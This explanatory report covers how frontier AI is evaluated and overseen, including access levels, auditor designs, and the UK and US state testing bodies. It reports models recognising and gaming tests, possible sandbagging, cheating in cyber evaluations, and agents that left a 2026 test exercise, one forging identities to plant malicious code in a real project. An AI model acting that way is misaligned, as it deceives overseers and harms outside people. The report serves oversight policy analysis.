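# Who evaluates advanced AI systems, and how: institutional designs for oversight

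## What evaluating and overseeing an AI system involves

Evaluation means testing an AI model to learn what it can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Oversight combines evaluation with the power to act on the results, for instance by holding back a release or imposing a fine. Both matter most for frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. The companies that train these models and decide whether to release them, called developers, have always tested their own models. By autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were also expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence, according to the NPR report *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026).

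### What there is to evaluate

To measure a capability, an evaluator sets the model a task, such as breaking into a simulated computer network, and records how often it succeeds. The score depends heavily on the software around the model, which gives it tools, memory and second attempts, and on how long the evaluator lets it run. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites hacking tests in which a tenfold larger budget improved performance by up to 59%, with scores still rising at the highest budget tried. A failed test therefore shows only that the model failed with that software and budget, and an attacker who let it run longer might get further. Some evaluators instead run human uplift studies, which measure how much better novices do at a dangerous task with the model's help than without it.

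Behaviour is what a model tends to do, such as deceiving its user or cheating on a task, as opposed to what it is capable of doing. It is harder to test than capability because a model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and act differently. Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in deceptive behaviour, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reason to believe that high scores might block its release. By OpenAI's account, the model still answered correctly, but its written reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected this kind of test in 52% of those runs and in none of the comparison runs. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is weak evidence of how it behaves at other times.

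Safeguards are the filters, monitors and trained refusals meant to keep a capable model from helping a criminal. Evaluators attack them as a criminal would, looking for a "jailbreak", which is wording that gets past them.

Overseeing an AI system also involves examining the company that develops it, including who can copy the model, who approves its release, and whether monitoring covers the staff's own use. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a model can do harm without ever reaching the public, through theft or use inside the firm, so tests of released products miss part of the risk. Checking such things requires an audit, in which outsiders use non-public information to assess a developer's claims and practices against a standard.

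### Testing, verifying, deciding, enforcing

People use "evaluation" loosely for several jobs that need different skills and authority. One is measurement, such as testing a model and finding that it completes a simulated break-in three times out of ten. Another is verification, which means checking whether a particular statement is true, such as a developer's claim that its filter stops 99% of requests for help with break-ins. A third is deciding whether a three-in-ten success rate is tolerable, which depends on what the public stands to gain and lose and on who bears the loss, so it can't be settled by measurement or verification alone. A verdict that the risk is too high has no effect unless someone can make the developer fix the model or withhold it.

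A laboratory may be excellent at testing AI systems but have no authority over anyone, and a regulator that can impose large fines may have no staff who can run the tests. Brundage and colleagues add that an audit needs a meaningful standard and strong incentives to meet it. Otherwise, an auditor can confirm that a company follows its own rules without establishing whether those rules are any good.

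### The developer as its own examiner

In most places, the law lets developers assess their own AI systems. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 136 provisions, of which 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 for assessment by an independent third party. Some provisions fall into both groups because they offer a choice.

A company that evaluates its own model has a strong financial incentive to find it safe, especially when it has spent heavily and a rival's launch is approaching. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a launch date. Even a scrupulous team can share its colleagues' blind spots. Outsiders cannot tell whether a team was scrupulous, because published results rarely give the exact test conditions or reveal whether the company softened a bad finding. At a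 workshop recorded in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, complained that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

Still, the developer knows things that no outside evaluator does, including what went into the training data, which internal tests went badly and which version will ship. Its staff can also test each version as soon as training produces it, while an outsider has to negotiate a contract and may then spend weeks on a version that differs from the one the public gets. The last argument for in-house evaluation is secrecy. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the defence think tank RUSI with support from Google, lists the risks of giving outsiders access, from theft of the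 model to leaks of methods for defeating its safeguards.

Secrecy looks like the weakest of these defences. Banks and drug makers show inspectors sensitive material under confidentiality agreements, in supervised rooms and through accounts that expire. An AI developer can let an evaluator work on a model without the model leaving the developer's servers. The argument that developers know their systems better than outsiders do is harder to answer, but it is also a reason to share more of that knowledge with outsiders.

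### What an evaluator can see

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) sorts evaluators' access into three levels, AL1 to AL3.

With black-box access (AL1), the evaluator sends requests and reads the replies, with little background information. If the model writes working malware, the evaluator has shown that it can, but a failure is much weaker evidence because evaluators can try only a small fraction of possible requests and another phrasing might have worked. Black-box access before release is still better than testing the public product, whose filters can hide what the underlying model can do.

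Grey-box access (AL2) adds a partial view of the model's internals and substantial documentation. The evaluator may see log-probabilities, which give the chance the model assigns to each possible next fragment of text. If a particular dangerous reply comes up once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who asks 1,000 times will miss it about nine times in ten, but one with log-probabilities can calculate the chance of that reply directly. The evaluator may also train the model further on examples it chooses, which can bring out abilities that safety training had suppressed. This gives a more reliable upper estimate of what a determined misuser could get the model to do.

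White-box access (AL3) lets evaluators inspect all of a system's internal workings and gives them comprehensive records of how the developer built and tested it. They can, for example, search for internal patterns that accompany lying and alter them to see what changes. Charnock and colleagues expect this level of access to produce the most accurate risk assessments, because such methods can expose dangerous capabilities that questioning misses. A leak at this level would also harm the developer most.

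The boundaries between levels of access are still unsettled. Charnock and colleagues count the model's raw written reasoning as black-box material, while Hurel and colleagues place it at the grey-box level. The difference matters because evaluators look in this reasoning for signs of sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance on a test. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaigning group, cites a warning by the non-profit evaluator METR that its tests of OpenAI's o3 model were "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning METR could not rule out that the model was capable of more than it showed.

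Short evaluations also limit what evaluators can conclude. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had one week. They think evaluations of up to about three weeks usually allow enough time only to run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses.

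All three levels concern a model, and an auditor of the company needs records, staff interviews and a view of models still in training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the case for access equal to an employee's, on the ground that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. In September 2026 frontier companies committed themselves to something close to this. (The AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues are a different scale, which grades whole audits by how much the auditor takes on trust.)

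### Four arrangements and how they fail

A government can set up a central public body to evaluate AI systems. Nine countries and the European Union belong to the international network of such bodies, now called NAAIMES (NAAIMES, 2026). The constant risk is capture, in which an evaluator comes to serve those it evaluates, or those who control its budget and staff, instead of the public. This can happen without bribery, as when a restaurant inspector who hopes for a job with a chain overlooks its violations. Private evaluators face the same risk. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) attacks AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluators, for missing pending job offers and for failing to address an evaluator's fear that companies will stop inviting it after a harsh verdict. Bak-Coleman is a hostile critic, but the second point holds wherever the company controls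 access, even if the evaluator acts in good faith.

Scrutiny can also be spread among hired auditors, non-profit testers, rival companies, customers and journalists, each examining what they can reach, with nobody in charge. This risks coordination failure, in which several bodies acting separately produce a bad result even though each acts reasonably from its own point of view. When one row at a concert stands to see better, the rows behind have to stand too, and everyone ends up standing with no better view than before. Audits can create a similar problem because they cost money and take time. Brundage and colleagues warn that if only careful developers submit to audits, they will fall behind careless ones, and the public will remain exposed to the least careful firm.

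Automated evaluators are programs that grade or flag an AI model's output. When the evaluator is itself an AI model, it is called a model judge. Automation suits systems that change constantly, since an audit finding can go out of date within days. But a fixed scoring rule encourages Goodharting, which means raising a measured score without raising, or while lowering, the quality it was meant to measure. If a call centre is told to keep calls short, for example, some of its staff will start hanging up on people. AI models also exploit scoring rules. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured in human working time. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours, but this fell to about 6 after human reviewers threw out the successes that came from exploiting loopholes, according to OpenAI.

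Human adjudication is a hybrid approach in which machines test, flag or argue and a person makes the final decision. This guards against the machines' errors only if the person is prepared to overrule them. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or other evidence should have corrected it, can prevent this, as when a driver follows the satnav past a "road closed" sign.

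### Five questions to ask of any evaluator

The terms of an oversight arrangement matter more than its type. Two government laboratories can differ more from each other than either does from a private auditor, so it helps to ask the same questions about each arrangement.

1. Who appoints the evaluator? A company free to choose its examiner can choose a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to stop developers from shopping around.

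2. Who pays? AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would bar any payment that depends on the findings, along with other significant business between the two sides. That leaves the ordinary fee. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, since charity is too unpredictable to sustain the field. Charity is not neutral money either, in the view of Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, who traces many evaluators to the same few donors and to staff who move between evaluators and AI companies.

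3. What may it see? The answer covers the model, the records and staff behind it, and the time allowed.

4. Who may publish? Developers usually grant access under private contracts, and can use them to influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. The Forum's signatories want evaluators to keep full editorial control. For the Canadian government's ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the minimum includes the method, the settings of the model, the caveats and any conflict of interest.

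5. Who can act on the result? Embedded evaluations "may not amount to much", according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), if the findings carry little weight in a developer's decisions.

### Public or private: what other industries do

Governments had to choose between public and private examiners long before AI. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, most of them American, in fields including aircraft safety, radio devices, medical software, company accounts and nuclear plant cybersecurity. It scores each regime on seven factors, using rough proxies where no direct measure existed.

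| Factor | What it asks | Stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Risk uncertainty | How well does anyone understand the risk? | Length of technical standards and share still in draft |
| Externalities | How badly could third parties suffer? | National risk register |
| Public salience | How much does the public care? | News search results over five years |
| Market size and concentration | How many firms need auditing? | Industry revenue and its spread across firms |
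| Verification costs | How hard is it to check a claim? | Invasiveness of the procedure |
| Information sensitivity | What harm could a leak do? | Government secrecy grades |
| Skill specificity | How rare is the expertise? | Salaries |

Public bodies did more of the oversight work where there were high stakes, high uncertainty, high checking costs, sensitive information and few firms in the market. In nuclear cybersecurity, for example, officials judge the evidence themselves. Private parties carry out most of the steps for radio devices, because the devices are too numerous and varied for officials to judge and a faulty one does relatively little harm.

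From this, Stein and colleagues derive a two-step procedure for choosing an auditor. The first step is to decide whether the audit is critical. If it is, a public body or an auditor it appoints should do it; an auditor chosen by the company is acceptable only where the risk is well understood and the test is standardised. The second step is to identify which eligible auditors have the staff, skill and access, or could build them efficiently. Private firms are better suited to large volumes of audits that don't involve sensitive information.

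Under one proposal for advanced AI, public bodies would run grey-box and white-box tests of critical risks, such as threats to national security. Private firms under public supervision could carry out black-box benchmarks and audits of governance and security. The public bodies would need an estimated several hundred auditing staff in a jurisdiction the size of the United States, with up to a dozen people working on a single threat.

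The study describes how states have divided the work and does not measure which divisions prevented harm. The authors assume that a regime works when its auditors suit its risks, so the nine cases cannot test that assumption. They also concede that the severity of AI's risks is disputed, and the first step of the procedure depends on that severity. The comparison does give a reason not to seek a single division of work for all of AI, since running a benchmark and searching a model for weapons knowledge have quite different requirements.

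*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an Oxford-led group, extends the same reasoning to who should write the tests. A public institute can write a test alone, which protects secrets but is expensive and does little for the wider field. It can bring in contractors, which takes more coordination. Grants to outside groups encourage experimentation but weaken quality control. A developer that writes its own tests has the expertise and access to the model, but also a conflict of interest.

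Thurnherr and colleagues first ask who has the skills, security clearance, money and model access that a test requires, and then which of those candidates would be quick and independent enough. Where independence is lacking, much depends on whether a public body could detect a test that does not work. They reach different conclusions for two examples concerning biological weapons. A test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for an advanced weapon may need classified knowledge and deep access to the model, so they would have public bodies write it in-house. A study of whether a model helps people with unclassified information needs biologists and hardly any special access, so governments could fund several outside groups to design it, and perhaps require developers to produce versions that others can verify.

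An institution can design tests for an AI system without having the means to run them. For a 2025 international exercise on AI agents, Kenya's AI Safety Institute built tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model itself (*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026). They also studied twelve African evaluation projects, in which evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the computers, funding and model access the tests relied on were at most partly independent.

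## The UK AI Security Institute: a state evaluator that depends on voluntary access

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own staff, software and simulated networks for running tests, but no law lets it compel a company to share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. It relies on the leading developers, most of them American, to share their models voluntarily. In autumn 2026, after the White House asked two of these companies to hold back their new models, this arrangement broke down for 17 days.

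### A laboratory inside a government department

The British government set up the institute in November 2023, after the first international summit on AI safety, and at first called it the AI Safety Institute. AISI describes itself as a directorate of the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology, which puts it under a minister, without the legal distance that an independent regulator has. Parliament can question it, though not always quickly. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained on behalf of a House of Commons committee that a request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that the institute had then offered a date when members would be away. (Byrne's letter places the AI minister in the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, so the parent department may have changed.)

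Taxpayers fund the institute's work. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) mentions £500 million in the Budget, but that covers AI-powered cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as frontier AI testing, so the institute can expect only a share. Bloomberg nonetheless describes it as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). Its technical team had more than 30 researchers by May 2024, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with attracting top technical people to government despite paying less than the private sector.

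The institute is publicly funded, so it does not need fees from developers, but it does need their permission to test closed models. It gets access through voluntary agreements with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament in July 2026 that the first three had given it their recent core frontier models before release, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). The institute can test open-weight models without permission, because anyone can download and run them, but these are some months behind the most capable systems. It found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

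AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, in areas including hacking, chemistry and biology, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Other AISI teams study whether models would sabotage safety research, how well they persuade people and how easily an attacker can get past their safeguards. One group attacks the monitors that frontier companies run internally to catch misbehaving models, which no outsider could do without the companies' help.

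The institute publishes many of its findings on its blog and releases free tools. The best known is Inspect, a software framework for running evaluations, which several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use. The institute therefore influences how others test AI systems, even systems it can't access.

### One test from start to finish

A cyber range is a simulated computer network, built by experts, in which a model tries to carry out a whole attack by itself. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company network. Once models can finish a test, it shows only that they are at least that capable, and further progress appears as faster or cheaper runs, so the institute built harder ranges.

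The hardest range, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research zones. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the American security firm SpecterOps helped to build it and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its defences. Unlike in earlier ranges, the designers did not plant a weak route for the models to find.

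Each model started with a connection to the network but no account on the company's Windows systems. Its task was to gain administrator control of the research zone, and the testers told it nothing else. They switched off the models' safeguards to measure capability alone.

Three OpenAI models took the test. The institute had a pre-release version of the newest, GPT-6.2 Astra, from 10 to 13 November.

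| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Henry de Zoete, who runs the institute, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen any of these behaviours in its earlier ranges.

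The model succeeded in all twelve attempts, which is unlikely to be luck. If its true success rate on this range were below about 78%, it would succeed twelve times out of twelve less than one time in twenty. It is less clear how far the result carries over to real companies, and the institute devoted much of its report to reasons for caution.

The network's machines ran automated protection, but no security staff monitored them or responded to the intrusion. This seems the most important gap, since a typical successful run lasted most of a day and real defenders might have noticed it. One Windows security feature was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small and had no cloud services, real users or ageing equipment, whereas most organisations rely on the cloud. These differences in size and make-up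 could make a real network easier or harder to attack.

The institute had also made an error in the range's router that let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. GPT-5.6 Sol still failed every time, which suggests that the error did not make the range easy. But nobody can tell from these runs how often the newer models would have succeeded without the error.

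Other limits mean the results may understate the models' abilities. The models might have done better with better supporting software, a bigger budget or a skilled human guiding them, and the institute did not measure how much they could help a human attacker.

OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability under its own rules when it launched the model in mid-November. The institute published its findings on 1 December and said that they supported the rating. It had measured a capability and helped verify a company's claim, while OpenAI decided what level of risk was acceptable and whether to release the model. The most visible official response came from the NCSC, which urged organisations to reassess their defences. One advantage of a government laboratory is that it can warn the people who protect a country's networks, even when it has no authority over the model's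 developer.

### The tests that reached real people

The routing error in Zero Energy affected only what the models could reach inside the simulation. The institute had a more serious failure a few months earlier. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, it ran 122 cyber tests of AI agents, which are models that use tools and take actions on their own. It later identified 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

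eWEEK reported that some agents interacted with real people and systems outside the exercise. In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created false online identities and used them to try to win over one of the project's maintainers. The attempt failed, and the institute found no resulting harm.

The testers had given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do. These conditions also made it possible for the agents to escape the exercise. Evaluators have to remove safeguards to avoid underestimating what a determined criminal could do, but they are then running a system more dangerous than any on public sale. Companies face the same problem. In the same month, OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached the AI company Hugging Face during a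 cyber evaluation.

AISI had some warning that agents were becoming hard to contain. In April it reported that an agent in one of its sealed test environments had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was, despite countermeasures. On 21 July, four days before the runs began, it reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

After discovering the unsanctioned actions, the institute published an incident report. On 1 October it described security changes to its frontier evaluations and the work that remained, and on 23 October it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had pursued the attack. It has also studied such behaviour in simulations, and found that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. Simulations avoid putting the public at risk, but models may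 behave differently if they recognise that they are being tested.

The institute deserves credit for publishing the details when it could have described the episode as a technical fault. But it was investigating itself, so the objection to developers evaluating their own models applies here too. Although the institute had less money at stake, it faced the same temptation to choose a comfortable explanation. A public evaluator that handles models with their safeguards off needs an outside party to check its security.

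### Seventeen days in autumn

Earlier in September, before the White House's request became public, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute access. The company said in its announcement that only a set of American organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access to partners in the US and abroad.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The institute would normally have tested such models first. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. The next day a British official confirmed to Bloomberg that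 the White House had made the request.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, so American developers could again give Britain early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) described the change as a sign of a softer American stance on international safety work. The interruption is usually put at 17 days, which matches the gap between the two newspaper reports, but it would be longer if counted from the release of Mythos 5.1. By 10 November the institute was testing GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch.

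The US justified the request by saying it should make sure its own systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. A senior official also told Politico that the request applied "because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

The security argument has some merit. If a model can break into well-defended networks, the first government to learn of it gains time to repair its own, and each additional laboratory that tests the model could leak the findings. This argument is more convincing for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had restricted anyway, than for models that both companies had just launched. The institute receives versions with the safeguards off, which ordinary customers don't, but making an ally's testers wait protects little once the public version is out.

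The episode fits the pattern of a coordination failure. American officials wanted to protect their own systems, British officials wanted to find problems before release, and the companies had products to launch and a request from their home government to consider. Each position was reasonable on its own, but together they meant that new models reached the market without a test that everyone involved had previously treated as routine. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute's pre-release evaluations with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. Early testing gives developers the chance to fix such problems before launch.

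Governments have little time to test a product before release, so making one wait for another is a problem. If a company allows a week and the first government uses all of it, the second has to test a product already in use.

Joint testing would have been a better arrangement, and the two countries had already done it. In April 2024 their institutes agreed to test models jointly and to share access, findings and staff. Later that year they jointly evaluated an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and as recently as July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability. Joint testing would not have given the Americans the head start they wanted, but the two sides could have agreed on a head start of a few days and then worked in parallel.

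That agreement offered no protection in September because the request came, according to Politico, from the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, and not from the American testing centre that works with the institute. Good relations between the institute and the centre offer little protection if a more senior part of either government can override them.

The term "coordination failure" also makes the two sides sound more equal than they were. The US government could interrupt Britain's access with a request, and the UK government had no comparable way to restore it. More meetings between the institutes would not remove that imbalance.

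### Whether to give it legal powers

Two months before the interruption, the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group on data and AI, had called for a dedicated British regulator that could compel companies to provide models for testing, set conditions for public release and intervene when someone identified a harm. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the group called the AI Security Institute's technical capacity world-class but objected that the institute relied on voluntary cooperation and had no connection to regulatory action, which meant Britain could identify a risk and have no means of preventing it.

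The events of the following months make that case look stronger, though more for some powers than for others. To make access compulsory, a British law could bar companies from selling a frontier model in Britain until the institute has tested it. If such a law had existed in September, Anthropic and OpenAI would have faced contradictory demands from two governments, and they could have obeyed both by launching later in Britain. British users would have waited while the rest of the world used untested models that could still be used to attack British networks. The law would have given the British government bargaining power, but it would not have guaranteed a test before release in the United States.

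Power over release would matter more in a case like GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute had the model in time and found that, with the safeguards off, it could successfully attack a simulated network, but the institute could only report the result. A regulator could have required evidence that the safeguards worked before allowing British sales. It would then have had to decide how much evidence was enough, and the institute's test could not settle that question.

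The law would also have to define what must be tested. An agent with internet access, passwords and permission to run code can do far more than the same model answering questions in a chat window. eWEEK's discussion of a future requirement implies that a rule covering only the underlying model could miss the kind of behaviour the institute saw in July.

Narayan defends the voluntary system without ruling out legislation, and the strongest argument for that system is trust. A company that cooperates by choice may show an evaluator unfinished models and internal monitoring systems, and may discuss a problem before fully understanding it. If the law compelled access, the company's lawyers would have a reason to provide only what the statute requires. The institute's work on companies' internal monitors, for example, involves access that would be hard to specify in a law.

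Supporters can also argue that researchers who accept lower pay to study frontier models might not accept it to fill in compliance forms. This objection is weaker against the Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal, because a separate regulator could hold the powers and bring the cases while the AI Security Institute continued its research.

Early access is the hardest benefit of the voluntary system to defend after September, because the institute had received it for years and then lost it at another government's request. An evaluator that relies on voluntary access might also soften its findings to keep that access. The institute's published work is somewhat reassuring, since the institute attributed most of the July incidents to Anthropic's model and reported that a new OpenAI model misbehaved more than its predecessors. But outsiders can't see what the institute chose to leave out, and a right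 of access would remove the reason for suspicion.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri recommend that the institute become less dependent on early access. They want it to help British testing firms become trusted suppliers, with the national accreditation service certifying those that meet its requirements. They also propose research on neglected problems such as tracing which agent took an action online. The institute would then have useful work even when a company or a foreign government withheld a model, although that work would not reveal the model's capabilities before its release.

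For now, the institute influences policy through ministers. On 29 November its directors briefed the Prime Minister on the growing risks from AI in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), and he asked them to publish the letter the following day. That afternoon Burnham warned a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK PM Andy Burnham warns AI could advance faster* (2026), Reuters reported that he cited an institute finding that such self-improvement had sped up sharply in recent months.

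Prime Minister Burnham responded within a day, which few private evaluators could get a head of government to do. Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, promised to seek an international agreement that includes independent checks on developers, and offered the institute's expertise to other countries. Burnham also asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, which they can decline.

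## The US federal testing centre: a state evaluator under political direction

In the United States, a small unit of the Commerce Department also tests frontier models. Like Britain's institute, it needs the developers' agreement to test closed models and has no power over their release, though other parts of the US government have shown that they can delay a release. In 2026 the White House reportedly gained more say over who runs the testing centre, what it publishes and whom it answers to.

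### One office with three names

The Biden administration created the centre in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* described CAISI as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

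According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre leads unclassified tests of AI abilities that could threaten national security, such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons. It also compares American systems with those of adversaries. According to the same page, the centre is also the industry's main point of contact in government and must guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. These roles fit together awkwardly, because an office that defends an industry's products overseas has a reason to avoid finding fault with them at home.

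The centre gets access to models through voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with it since the Biden administration, and on 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, as they do in Britain, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that later in May the Commerce Department removed the details of the three agreements from its website without explanation.

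The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer puts the centre's 2026 funds nearer $15 million, counting a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund that the centre is spending over two years. The British institute has more than three times as many staff. The American centre has some of the strongest technical people in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. But the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British testers and none found by the Americans, though the centre may have reported some privately.

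### April to November 2026

Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, started as the centre's director on Monday 20 April and was out by Thursday. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) relays the Washington Post's account, in which anonymous sources attributed the removal to White House concern about Burns's time at Anthropic, which was then in a bitter dispute with the administration. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a milder account, in which the Commerce Department chose someone else while Burns was still being onboarded. The replacement is undisputed, but the evidence for the motive comes from unnamed sources.

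The new director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed the resignation on 20 July, and an unnamed official there told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became acting head of the centre. The department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, but the centre still had none in November.

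In the meantime, Trump had given the most sensitive testing to other agencies. His executive order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The Commerce Department is consulted, through NIST, on the design of this system, but the order does not list it among those the NSA's director consults about which models are covered. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

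A week later the Wall Street Journal reported, from unnamed sources, that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told the centre to pause its public reports while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* gives the reported reason as growing concern that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre would go on testing internally. A White House spokeswoman answered only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

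The centre kept publishing assessments of Chinese models during the pause. In July it and Britain's institute published their joint assessment of Kimi K3, and the centre also posted an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model released a week after the reported order to stop. The public could therefore still read about the weaknesses of foreign competitors, while reports on American models had apparently stopped. Citing press reports, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, complained to Lutnick that the reports on Chinese models no longer covered censorship and propaganda, which the administration's own AI plan had told the centre to study.

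On 3 August the White House said it had finished the voluntary testing framework the order called for, but declined to say what was in it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Outsiders had expected to read the framework because the order classifies only the hacking benchmarks. An unnamed White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

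Outsiders know the framework's contents only through people who spoke anonymously. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, citing these sources, reports that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either phrase. Several officials share the review, so no single office is responsible for it. During the review, the models stay in high-security storage, with detailed logs of who uses them and limits on employee access. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the final product, which makes the test more relevant to the public but leaves less time to fix any problems found.

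Attendees at the August briefing could not photograph or scan the document, so the companies are working largely from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September. The same sources said the document contained no process for publicly reporting incidents that models cause before release. Smaller developers are worse off. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) points out that they cannot see the thresholds or the list of trusted partners. Secrecy also affects enforcement, because an official could relax an unpublished standard for one company without anyone outside noticing.

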